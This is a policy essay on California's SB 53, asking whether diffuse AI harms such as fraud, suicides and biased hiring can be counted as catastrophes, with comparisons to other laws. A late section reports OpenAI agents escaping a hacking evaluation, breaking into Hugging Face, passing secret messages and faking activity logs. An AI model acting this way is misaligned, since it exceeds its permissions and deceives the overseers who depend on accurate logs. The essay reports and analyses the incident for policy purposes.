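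Even a successful case may recover little. The court made Qchex's operators give up $535,358 in revenue, about 0.1% of the value of the suspect checks. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC usually relied on for such orders doesn't allow them, which leaves the agency with slower ways to recover money.

### Judging a pattern

American product-safety law has no minimum number of victims either. A company must report a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard", meaning a substantial risk of injury to the public. Under the statute, a defect may qualify because of its pattern, the number of defective products sold or the severity of the risk.

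Under the regulations of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019), which enforces the law, any one of these factors can be enough. A single defective product can qualify if the injury would be serious or is likely to happen. A few defective products that could never seriously hurt anyone usually don't qualify. A fault that injures one user in 10,000 is therefore a minor matter in a hundred toasters, but in ten million it would injure about a thousand people and be a major one.

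Companies also have to report early. The Consumer Product Safety Commission tells them not to wait until someone dies, and lists complaints, lawsuits and epidemiological studies among the evidence they should consider. It treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by investigating complaints with reasonable care. An AI developer that avoided studying its users' death rates would face more risk under a rule like this than under California's law.

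In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises* (2004), the Ninth Circuit upheld a $300,000 penalty against a company that hadn't reported that its juicers could shatter during use. The company argued that failing to file one report was one violation, but the court counted a separate violation for each juicer, as the statute required. The same statute caps the total penalty for "any related series of violations", so it uses one unit to count violations and a larger one to limit punishment, while SB 53 uses only one unit.

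The main difficulty in applying this approach to AI is deciding what counts as a defect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission uses the example of a knife, which can badly injure people but isn't defective, because it has to be sharp to be useful. A metallic kite that can touch power lines is defective, even though the metal makes it prettier. A chatbot's warm, agreeable manner is harder to classify, since it may both help lonely users and encourage delusions.

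Companies also can't always tell from the factors in advance whether they must report. The agency decides case by case and urges companies to report if in doubt. A developer with hundreds of millions of users receives complaints about almost everything, so it might send the state thousands of reports, more than officials have time to read. The existing law probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot, because it was written for physical goods.

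### Protecting a public right

In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some people suffer much more than others. The state's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies partly on this doctrine.

Courts don't simply add up private injuries under that wording, even though it seems ideal for diffuse harm. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, describes a public right as collective, unlike each person's right not to be defrauded or negligently injured. In its example, polluting a stream is a public nuisance if it kills the fish where everyone may fish, but not merely because it stops fifty or a hundred landowners from using the water on their own land.

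On this view, a million frauds aren't a public nuisance just because there are so many. A lawyer would have to identify something the public shares, such as a payment system people can trust. Courts might accept that, but almost any widespread private harm can be redescribed in the same way. For example, biased hiring could be described as interference with a fair job market, and suicides as a threat to public health.

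California courts have been fairly willing to hold companies liable for harm spread across many homes. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), ten cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The paint was in private houses, and the local governments couldn't show which company's paint was on which wall. The appeals court still held three companies liable for the cost of finding and removing lead paint in homes built before 1951. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

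Local and state governments tried the same doctrine against companies that made, distributed or sold opioid painkillers. The total harm was enormous, with hundreds of thousands of overdose deaths, but each death had many causes, including doctors, dealers and the patient's own history. The companies have agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion. When judges had to rule on the claims, the results varied widely:

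- In Oklahoma, a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019. The state's highest court reversed the decision in 2021.
- In California, a judge ruled for four manufacturers in 2021. Prescriptions had risen, but the local governments hadn't shown how much of the rise was medically inappropriate and due to misleading marketing.
- In Ohio, a jury found three pharmacy chains liable to two counties, and a federal judge ordered them to pay about $650 million. The state's supreme court then held in 2024 that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished such claims.

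The California opioid ruling shows that the doctrine doesn't remove the problem of proof. The total was clear, but the judge wanted to know how much of it was wrongful and caused by the companies. A state that sued over a 1% rise in suicides would have to answer the same question with much weaker evidence.

The Oklahoma court gave three reasons for its decision: selling a product rarely violates a public right, a manufacturer doesn't control a product after selling it, and a ruling the other way could make a manufacturer liable forever. The argument about control is much weaker when applied to an AI developer that runs its model on its own computers, because the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time. It still applies to a developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download.

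Public nuisance is a poor basis for a duty to assess risks in advance. Courts define the public right at issue after the harm has happened, so an AI developer training a model in 2026 would have to guess which rights judges in each state might recognize in 2030.

### Listing collective harms

The EU's AI Act lists the kinds of harm that matter and mostly leaves out numbers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces its definition of a serious incident, an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four outcomes:

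- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that any one of the four is enough, so a single death qualifies. Discrimination falls under the third.

Like SB 53, the act doesn't define "incident". Companies complained about such vague terms, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) partly clarifies the term for high-risk systems, which include hiring software. Its examples of incidents include misclassifications and drops in accuracy, neither of which has to happen at one moment. The guidance is also meant to follow the OECD, which defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of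 events".

In one of the European Commission's own examples, a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. This infringes fundamental rights, and the provider must report it. To avoid too many reports, the Commission's draft covers only infringements that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale", but it doesn't specify how many applicants that means.

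The draft European guidance is less helpful for deaths that can be estimated across a group but not traced to individuals. It says an AI system causes harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably wouldn't have. A user's suicide that has a 1% chance of being due to a chatbot doesn't meet that test, and neither does any of the other users' suicides, even though the chatbot caused 140 of them. Europe doesn't use California's threshold of 50, but its test for causation still applies to each person separately. For property, the draft assesses each damaged item separately and suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This approach doesn't add up small losses, even if there are a million of them.

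The act has a separate term, "widespread infringement", for an unlawful act or omission that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. In one version of the definition, the same operator must be doing this in at least three countries at the same time. The European Commission lists public health and the functioning of democratic institutions among these collective interests. The draft requires a report only if the infringement is also a serious incident, so the term's main effect is to shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to two.

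It is unclear how much of this applies yet. A law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main duties for hiring software and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include the rules on which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty is in a later chapter, but a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until the postponed rules apply.

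Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which uses the same definition of a serious incident. The EU presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that these rules required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office. They warn that the rules may not cover future incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

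These developers also have to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the EU's nearest equivalent of catastrophic risk. It means a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The effects must be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. The definition doesn't mention incidents, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because the harm would come from a million separate conversations.

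The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble the conduct listed in California's law. Developers must also consider a longer list of examples of other risks, including discrimination and threats to public mental health and economic security, and decide which are systemic for their model.

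If a developer decides that a risk is systemic, the code requires the developer to make particular people responsible for managing it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. So, at least in principle, someone at the company would be accountable for a rise in suicides.

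But the developer makes the first decision, and it has good arguments under the definition for leaving diffuse harms out, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people with simple arithmetic, and pymetrics screened applicants with models far smaller than any chatbot, so a developer could reasonably say that discrimination isn't specific to its frontier model. This would be harder to argue about a model that forms long, persuasive relationships with lonely people.

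### Four ways to rewrite the definition

A legislature could use these laws to replace the words "a single incident" in SB 53. Three earlier examples are useful for testing the possible replacements:

- **Fraud.** One unsupervised agent takes $1,200 from each of a million people over a year, $1.2 billion in all.
- **Suicides.** A model with 100 million users raises their suicide rate by 1%, which adds 140 deaths a year.
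- **Hiring.** A biased model costs a million older applicants $1.5 billion in expected pay.

Changing the counting rule alone would help only with the fraud. To cover the suicides or the hiring, a legislature would also have to expand or drop the list of conduct. For the hiring, it would have to count lost pay as well.

SB 1047's early draft used the phrase "**related incidents**" for cyberattacks, but it is unclear which incidents count as related. Federal racketeering law has a similar problem. In *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989), the US Supreme Court said that crimes are related if they have similar purposes, results, participants, victims or methods. The agent's million thefts easily pass that test. The thefts of a thousand gangs that have never heard of each other might also pass, if all of them left their agents unsupervised and the agents used similar methods. If sharing a model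 were enough to make incidents related, the phrase would exclude almost nothing.

The phrase also depends on someone being able to identify the incidents. Nobody could tell which suicides were the 140 extra ones, so only deaths with revealing chat records could count.

SB 53 included the phrase "**course of conduct**" until the summer of 2025. California's stalking law defines it as two or more acts, over any length of time, that show "a continuity of purpose". The agent's thefts count together because it has one purpose all year, but those of the thousand gangs don't, since each gang has its own purpose. A hiring model that applies one policy to every applicant would also fit fairly well. The suicides wouldn't, unless the model was trying to cause them.

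This is the smallest change that would cover the fraud, and it would cover little else as long as the list of conduct stayed. But it has no time limit. An agent that stole $100 million a year would count as causing a catastrophe in its eleventh year, although most people would see it as a steady crime problem long before then. Legislators could fix this by adding a time limit of one or two years.

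One method is to total the harm over twelve months. Congress used it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Under the Act, a hack can become a more serious crime if it causes losses of at least $5,000 to one or more people "during any 1-year period". An AI law could likewise add up a year's deaths, injuries and property losses from listed conduct to which a model materially contributed.

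The fraud would count, and so would a thousand gangs' unsupervised agents, since the total doesn't depend on who started them. If the law also dropped the list of conduct, the 140 suicides would count too. But a popular model would reach a fixed total much more easily. About 12 in every 100,000 Americans die in traffic each year, or about 12,000 among 100 million users. If those users followed a model's directions, and the directions made fatal crashes 0.5% more common, the model would cause 60 deaths and cross the threshold, while a model that caused the deaths of 40 of its 10,000 users would not.

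A rate of harm per million users adjusts for a product's popularity. California already uses a rate for chemicals. Under Proposition 65, a business must warn people about a listed carcinogen unless lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people. Regulators usually estimate this from animal studies, so they don't have to identify the people who got cancer from the exposure.

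If an AI law set the limit at one extra death per million users a year, the suicides (1.4 per million) would exceed it and the bad directions (0.6 per million) would not. But one death among a model's 10,000 users is 100 per million, so a single death could classify a small model as catastrophic. The limit would also have to count only extra deaths, not all deaths, or a chatbot for people in crisis would exceed it because its users are already at high risk.

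Per-user rates work badly for fraud because the victims needn't be users. A loss of $1.2 billion is $12 per user for a model with 100 million users and $2.40 for one with 500 million. With a limit of $10 per user, whether the fraud counted would depend on how many unrelated people used the model. Hiring has the same problem, since employers use the model and applicants bear the loss. A law could divide by the number of people affected instead, but then a fraud that took a large sum from one person would have a higher rate than one that took small sums from millions.

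The table compares the four wordings. The third column applies if the law also drops the list of conduct and counts lost pay.

| Wording | Lets in if the rest of SB 53 stays | Lets in if all conduct and lost pay count | What someone must measure | What it sweeps in by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related incidents | The fraud | The fraud, probably the hiring, and suicides with clear chat records | Each incident and what connects it to the others | Separate crimes that happen to use similar methods |
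| Course of conduct | The fraud | The fraud and probably the hiring | Whether one purpose or policy continued | Modest harms that add up over many years |
| Total over twelve months | The fraud | All three | All the extra harm in a year | Tiny risks from very popular models |
| Rate per million users | The fraud, if the model has few enough users | The suicides; the fraud and the hiring, if the model has few enough users | Extra harm and the number of users | One or two deaths among a small model's users |

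No single wording handles all three cases well. "Course of conduct", with a time limit, works best for the fraud. For biased hiring, counting is mostly irrelevant. It is simpler to name discrimination as a reportable harm, as the EU does, than to work out the dollar value of a million lost chances and decide whether they are one incident.

For the suicides, using both a total and a rate would work better than using either alone. If the law required more than 50 extra deaths in a year and more than one per million users, the 1% rise would count, but neither the bad directions nor the single death among 10,000 users would. However, a model with a billion users could cause 900 deaths a year without meeting the rate requirement.

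A 1% rise in suicides is too small to measure directly within a year, so even with a well-chosen limit, legislators would have to accept estimates, as California does for carcinogens. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to lower the figure from 1.4 suicides per million to 0.7 and exclude them from the definition.

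## Why did legislators confine these laws to single incidents, and what do critics say?

Until the summer of 2025, SB 53 counted harm from a "course of conduct", and the committee analysis of the final bill doesn't explain why legislators removed those words. The law's supporters have explained why they wanted a narrow law in general. Some of their reasons support counting one incident at a time, but most support narrowing the law in other ways, such as covering few companies or imposing few requirements on them.

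### The case for a narrow law

In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (Zeff, 2025), Wiener said that SB 53 was about catastrophes and was never meant to cover every risk from AI. Other bills dealt with problems such as discrimination and scams.

Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would accept, because the governor had vetoed SB 1047. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said they had worked hard on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". The bill passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, the San Francisco Public Press reported. A broader bill might have failed, leaving California with no reporting rule for frontier models.

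The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives a libertarian version of the case. It praises SB 53 for making companies disclose what they do instead of telling them how to build models or making them wait for approval, and for placing the heavier duties only on large firms. It doesn't discuss how to count incidents.

Because these laws focus on a few large firms, it is fair to leave much diffuse harm to other laws. Pymetrics wasn't a frontier developer, and a gang can run scams on a small model, so these laws would miss a lot of fraud and discrimination however they counted the harm.

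But a law can place light requirements on a few companies and still count connected harms together. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented SB 53 as a transparency rule for the largest AI companies. The bill's draft from the day before still counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The plan to regulate a few firms lightly therefore came before the single-incident requirement and didn't depend on it.

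A more direct argument for counting single incidents is that they give developers a clear trigger for reporting. The deadlines for incident reports are short, so a developer's staff need to know when they start. Staff can usually date a break-in, whereas they wouldn't discover a 1% rise in suicides on a particular day. This is a good reason to be careful about which events start a reporting deadline, but it doesn't apply to the risk assessments that developers make before any harm has occurred.

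Supporters can also argue that the worst harms can't be put right afterward. A bank can refund a stolen $1,200, but if an engineered virus kills a million people, no company could pay for the damage, and most of the people with a claim would be dead. The economist Steven Shavell made a general version of this argument in a 1984 paper. He argued that one reason to regulate dangerous activities in advance, instead of relying on lawsuits, is that the company responsible couldn't afford to pay for the harm.

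Shavell's other reason for regulating in advance, however, was that victims may never sue. Each may have lost too little to bother, or be unable to trace the harm to its source. This describes diffuse harm well. The case for regulating diffuse harm in advance is weaker than for a pandemic, because class actions and state attorneys general can combine small claims. But someone who accepts Shavell's argument for catastrophes has some reason to accept it for a million losses of $1,500 too.

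The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the list of conduct by arguing that the conduct was new. They wrote that each item would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models. A search engine might lead someone to facts about dangerous pathogens, but a frontier model could help them make one. Models can also act with little or no prompting, so they can commit crimes and deceive people in ways that earlier software couldn't.

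By that standard, biased hiring formulas and Robodebt are old problems, but some diffuse harms are new. No human con artist could hold a million personal conversations at once, and no earlier product could talk to a suicidal teenager every night for months and answer whatever the teenager typed. Legislators guided by novelty had good reason to consider these cases too.

### Do other laws cover the rest?

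Leaving other harms to other laws works only if those laws do a similar job. California has laws for those other harms, but they mostly apply after the harm has happened, or to the business that uses the model instead of the company that trained it.

| Harm | Other California law | What the other law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Theft and consumer protection laws | A duty on developers to estimate how much fraud a new model will make possible |
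| Suicide and mental illness | SB 243 and ordinary lawsuits | A count of the people a chatbot made worse |
| Biased hiring | Civil rights law, with regulations on hiring software | A duty to test for bias before using the software |

The hiring regulations, from the state's Civil Rights Council, took effect in October 2025. If a rejected applicant sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested its software for bias, but the regulations don't require testing.

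Wiener was right that other bills dealt with other risks, but some of the bills that might have filled these gaps never became law. In October 2025, within weeks of signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited how employers use automated systems to discipline or fire workers. He also vetoed a bill to keep companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm.

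SB 53 requires large developers to look for a danger in advance and publish a summary of what they find. No other state law does this for most diffuse harm. Adding such a requirement for two or three kinds of diffuse harm would be a modest change. Legislators could do it in a separate act with its own definition, and the arguments for a narrow SB 53 don't rule that out.

### Real harms and hypothetical ones

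Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley and then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the best-known objection to this whole approach. In August 2024 she wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She and seven other California members of Congress also wrote to Newsom about the bill.

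SB 53 is more open to this objection than SB 1047 was, because its list of crimes is shorter and it has no clause on harms of comparable severity.

The committee staff's analysis helps Lofgren's case. It borrows three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks come from many people and institutions depending on a few models. They include disruption of the job market, loss of privacy, environmental damage, and failures in healthcare or finance if a widely used model has a flaw. Staff wrote that some of the risks in the report, such as bias, privacy violations and job losses, had already had real effects, and that the loss of human control was less established. Yet SB 53's list of conduct includes loss of control but not bias or job losses.

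Supporters reasonably reply that legislators can't wait for a disaster before acting, because the first one may be the one they needed to prevent. Harms that are already happening have victims who can complain, sue and vote. It has also become harder to call these risks hypothetical since a group of AI agents broke into another company on their own. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna nonetheless told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna said the federal government should be the one to regulate.

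The reply explains why the law should cover catastrophes, but not why it should exclude everything else. Staff quoted the International AI Safety Report on an "evidence dilemma", in which rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Making companies disclose what they know is a sensible response, since it costs little and produces evidence. But the evidence on whether chatbots raise suicide rates is also thin, and developers hold most of it. If the law is meant to produce evidence, it has as much reason to cover uncertain diffuse harms as uncertain disasters.

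Removing the single-incident requirement wouldn't satisfy Lofgren. Suppose a flaw in one frontier model causes hundreds of hospitals to give the wrong doses on the same morning, and 60 patients die. This is one of the systemic failures that staff described, and it is arguably a single incident. It still isn't a catastrophe under SB 53, because a miscalculated dose isn't a cyberattack, a listed crime or an escape from control. Critics who want the law to cover known harms would first need to change the list of conduct it covers.

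### An arbitrary number

Another objection is that the threshold is arbitrary. SB 53's drafters cut the number from 100 to 50 in one summer, and New York's original RAISE Act also used 100. This history suggests that the number came more from bargaining than from calculation.

The threshold's casualty and damage figures are at least roughly in proportion. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at nearly $14 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. By that measure, 50 deaths equal about $700 million, fairly close to $1 billion. The comparison doesn't hold for injuries, because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death.

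Any numerical limit, such as a speed limit, will seem arbitrary near the line, but for sudden disasters the exact number hardly matters. A developer worried about an engineered virus is considering thousands or millions of deaths, and would reach the same conclusion whether the threshold was 50 deaths or 500.

The number matters much more for diffuse harm, which grows gradually. A model with a very small effect on its users' health may contribute to 45 deaths one year and 55 the next, and the estimates will be too rough to tell the years apart. A developer could bring its estimate below 50 by choosing slightly different assumptions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the number and drop the words "a single incident", and it is one reason to ask developers for their estimates and the range of uncertainty instead of asking whether the total is above 50.

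### Is the definition too broad?

Some critics think even the final definition covers too much. In September 2025 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry associations, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, although committee staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

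The Chamber's coalition had asked in July for theft by deception and blackmail to be removed from the list. The request is reasonable, since people committed both crimes long before AI, and a company that has to plan for every crime its model might commit may pay less attention to biological weapons. But the threshold already limits this distraction, because a theft counts only if it could exceed $1 billion. The staff's point about autonomy is also stronger for theft than for most crimes, because a model that steals without anyone directing it is a new kind of problem and can't be arrested.

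The Reason Foundation worries that the regular summaries large developers send the state, even when nothing has changed, will become "bureaucratic sludge". Adding diffuse harms would make the problem worse, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users will always have some fraud, distress and bias to describe, and it could bury an important finding under pages of routine ones.

The foundation also criticizes the fixed computing threshold for the opposite reason, that it may eventually cover too little. It says the efficiency of AI algorithms often doubles every 16 months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations four years later using an eighth of the computing, well below the threshold. Legislators would then need to update the threshold to keep covering the same dangers.

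### The attack on Hugging Face

The first serious test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such behavior. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed its role five days later.

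Apart from its size, the attack looked a lot like the catastrophes in SB 53. It was a single incident in which frontier models carried out a cyberattack with no human directing them.

Jonathan Snow told legislators at a hearing on August 10 that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

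The law's numerical thresholds worked as its supporters would have hoped, since nobody seriously argues that the attack came close to them. People disagree about the reporting category for models that deceive their developers, the only category that requires no actual harm.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) read the exclusion more narrowly, as applying only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Their reading fits the text better. If every safety test were exempt, a developer would never have to report what an unreleased model did during a test, even if the model deceived the testers.

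Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is hard to call anything but deception, so this part of the test now looks much easier to meet. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before the investigation was published.

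The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could argue that hundreds of agents that coordinate a real attack and falsify their records are more dangerous than anything a developer had previously disclosed. OpenAI could answer that stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than causing mass death. A judge could accept either argument, but the case for a duty to report is stronger than it was at the hearing.

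Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The bill would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. Lawyers could still have argued about the word "demonstrably", much as they now argue about "materially".

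### Cheap duties and expensive ones

Arnold and Llerena accept most of the case for a narrow law in the lesson they draw from the attack. They write that if companies have to report only deaths and enormous losses, the state will learn little that it didn't already know. A short report is almost no burden on a company, so the law can require one in many situations, and legislators can keep the narrow definition for more burdensome duties.

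SB 53 uses the same narrow definition for safety frameworks, which take a lot of work, and for deciding whether some incidents need a brief report. The arguments about cost and focus support a narrow definition for the frameworks, but they give little reason to leave near misses unreported to the state.

One fix would be to make developers report stolen model weights and losses of control even if nobody is hurt. An earlier draft of the bill partly did this by requiring them to report code theft that did no physical harm, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

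This repair would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but would do almost nothing about diffuse harm, because a biased hiring model or a chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice hasn't escaped anyone's control. The attack also didn't test the single-incident requirement, since everyone agreed that there had been one incident. People who cite the attack as proof that the law fails to protect the public are right about near misses, but they need other evidence that it fails to protect people from fraud, suicide or discrimination.

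The more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General resemble diffuse harm. Most may have been trivial on their own, and SB 53 treats each one separately, but a regulator would want to know the total and whether it was rising.

Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that don't need an urgent response, and say that laws could let companies combine the events and leave out names. A developer could then give the state a total every few months. Such reports would also suit small harms to users. A company could report the number of confirmed scams that used its model, or the results of its latest bias tests, and nobody would have to decide whether they formed one incident.

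### California v. OpenAI

California could act against OpenAI without meeting SB 53's threshold. In August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that the company posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States", City & State PA (2026) reported. They said OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit followed on November 16.

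The complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires a catastrophe. The California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and the company claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies.

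That last accusation could make SB 53 relevant to the case again. If the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework, the attack may have exposed a violation of the act, even though the company had no duty to report the attack.

OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions.

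The unfair competition law is also much better than SB 53 at adding up small wrongs. It allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about a company accused of lying to sell encyclopedias, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who heard the lies. A company that misled a million Californians about safety could in theory owe $2.5 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, though judges rarely impose anything close to the limit.

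Supporters of a narrow law can fairly say that older laws still apply when SB 53 doesn't. But a lawsuit is a slow way to get information. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and the complaint says OpenAI still hadn't given the state details of all the incidents it knew about. A state can also sue only over problems it knows about. It learned of this one because Hugging Face noticed the intruders and both companies disclosed the attack publicly. A slight bias or a small rise in suicides is unlikely to be noticed and disclosed in the same way.

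### Proposals to change the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company hadn't supported the bill until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted the law to cover models during training and testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

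This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and it requires no minimum amount of harm. But it applies only to attacks on third parties. According to the attorney general's complaint, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator access, which the wording wouldn't cover. It also wouldn't cover a scam that tricks people into sending money without breaking into anything.

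Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed the specific request but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI described itself as a supporter of SB 53. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Both points are reasons to check what the amendment leaves out, though neither is an argument against it.

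OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether there was time to act on it. Newsom's September order for new safety plans revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang. The reporting gap still seemed open in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but says California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

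The Carnegie group knows the law well but isn't detached from it. One of its members, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose advice SB 53 follows and has since joined Anthropic. Another member now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

The group's other priorities are testing models better and preparing for AI that automates its own development. Like OpenAI's request, they are about powerful models doing something dramatic. Arnold and Llerena come closer to addressing diffuse harm. They would include a wider range of harms where the duties are light, but they don't propose a new way to count them.

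Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any amendment that legislators pass next year.

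## Can scattered harms add up to a catastrophe?

More than 100 people die on American roads on an average day, about twice SB 53's threshold of 50. Few people would call those deaths a catastrophe, but almost everyone would if the same 100 people died in one pile-up.

The word "catastrophe" has at least four meanings. It can mean that the total harm is large, that it comes suddenly, that a society can't cope with it, or that nobody can undo it. A major earthquake is a catastrophe in nearly every sense, so people seldom need to say which one they mean. They do need to specify when discussing diffuse harm, because it can be large and permanent without being sudden.

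| Meaning of "catastrophe" | Part of the state laws' definition? |
|---|---|
| A large total | Yes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property |
| Suddenness | Partly: the harm must come from a single incident, but victims can die months later |
| A society unable to cope | No |
| Harm that nobody can undo | No: a stolen billion counts even if the victims get it back |

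The ability to cope is central in emergency planning. The United Nations has defined a disaster as a serious disruption that exceeds a community's ability to cope using its own resources. *Investigation*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, similarly defines a major incident as one that "demands a response beyond the routine". By that test, 50 deaths are a catastrophe for a town with one small hospital, but not for the United States, where about 8,400 people die every day.

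HSE's guidance adds that events too small to be major incidents on their own may qualify "when considered together". SB 53 doesn't allow this. HSE can be more flexible because the major-incident label mainly affects how it handles an investigation and doesn't impose yearly duties on a company.

Permanence matters most to philosophers who write about human extinction. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. For Ord, a true catastrophe has to happen at one decisive moment, so a series of setbacks that is terrible only in total doesn't qualify. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes and disputes Ord's definition in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Ord's standard is much higher than California's, but both definitions require one event.

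### Fifty deaths at once

HSE has used almost the same number as SB 53. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people "in a single event" be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. This limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical plant next to a housing estate. The match is probably a coincidence, since SB 53's number was originally 100.

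This limit is strict. If the accident kills exactly 50 people, a one-in-5,000 chance each year means an average of one death per century. In the same document, HSE treats an annual risk of death of one in a million as low enough for most people to accept. Across 50 million people, that risk means an average of 50 deaths a year, 5,000 times as many. The gap is enormous, even though the comparison exaggerates it somewhat because the limit applies to each hazardous site and Britain has many.

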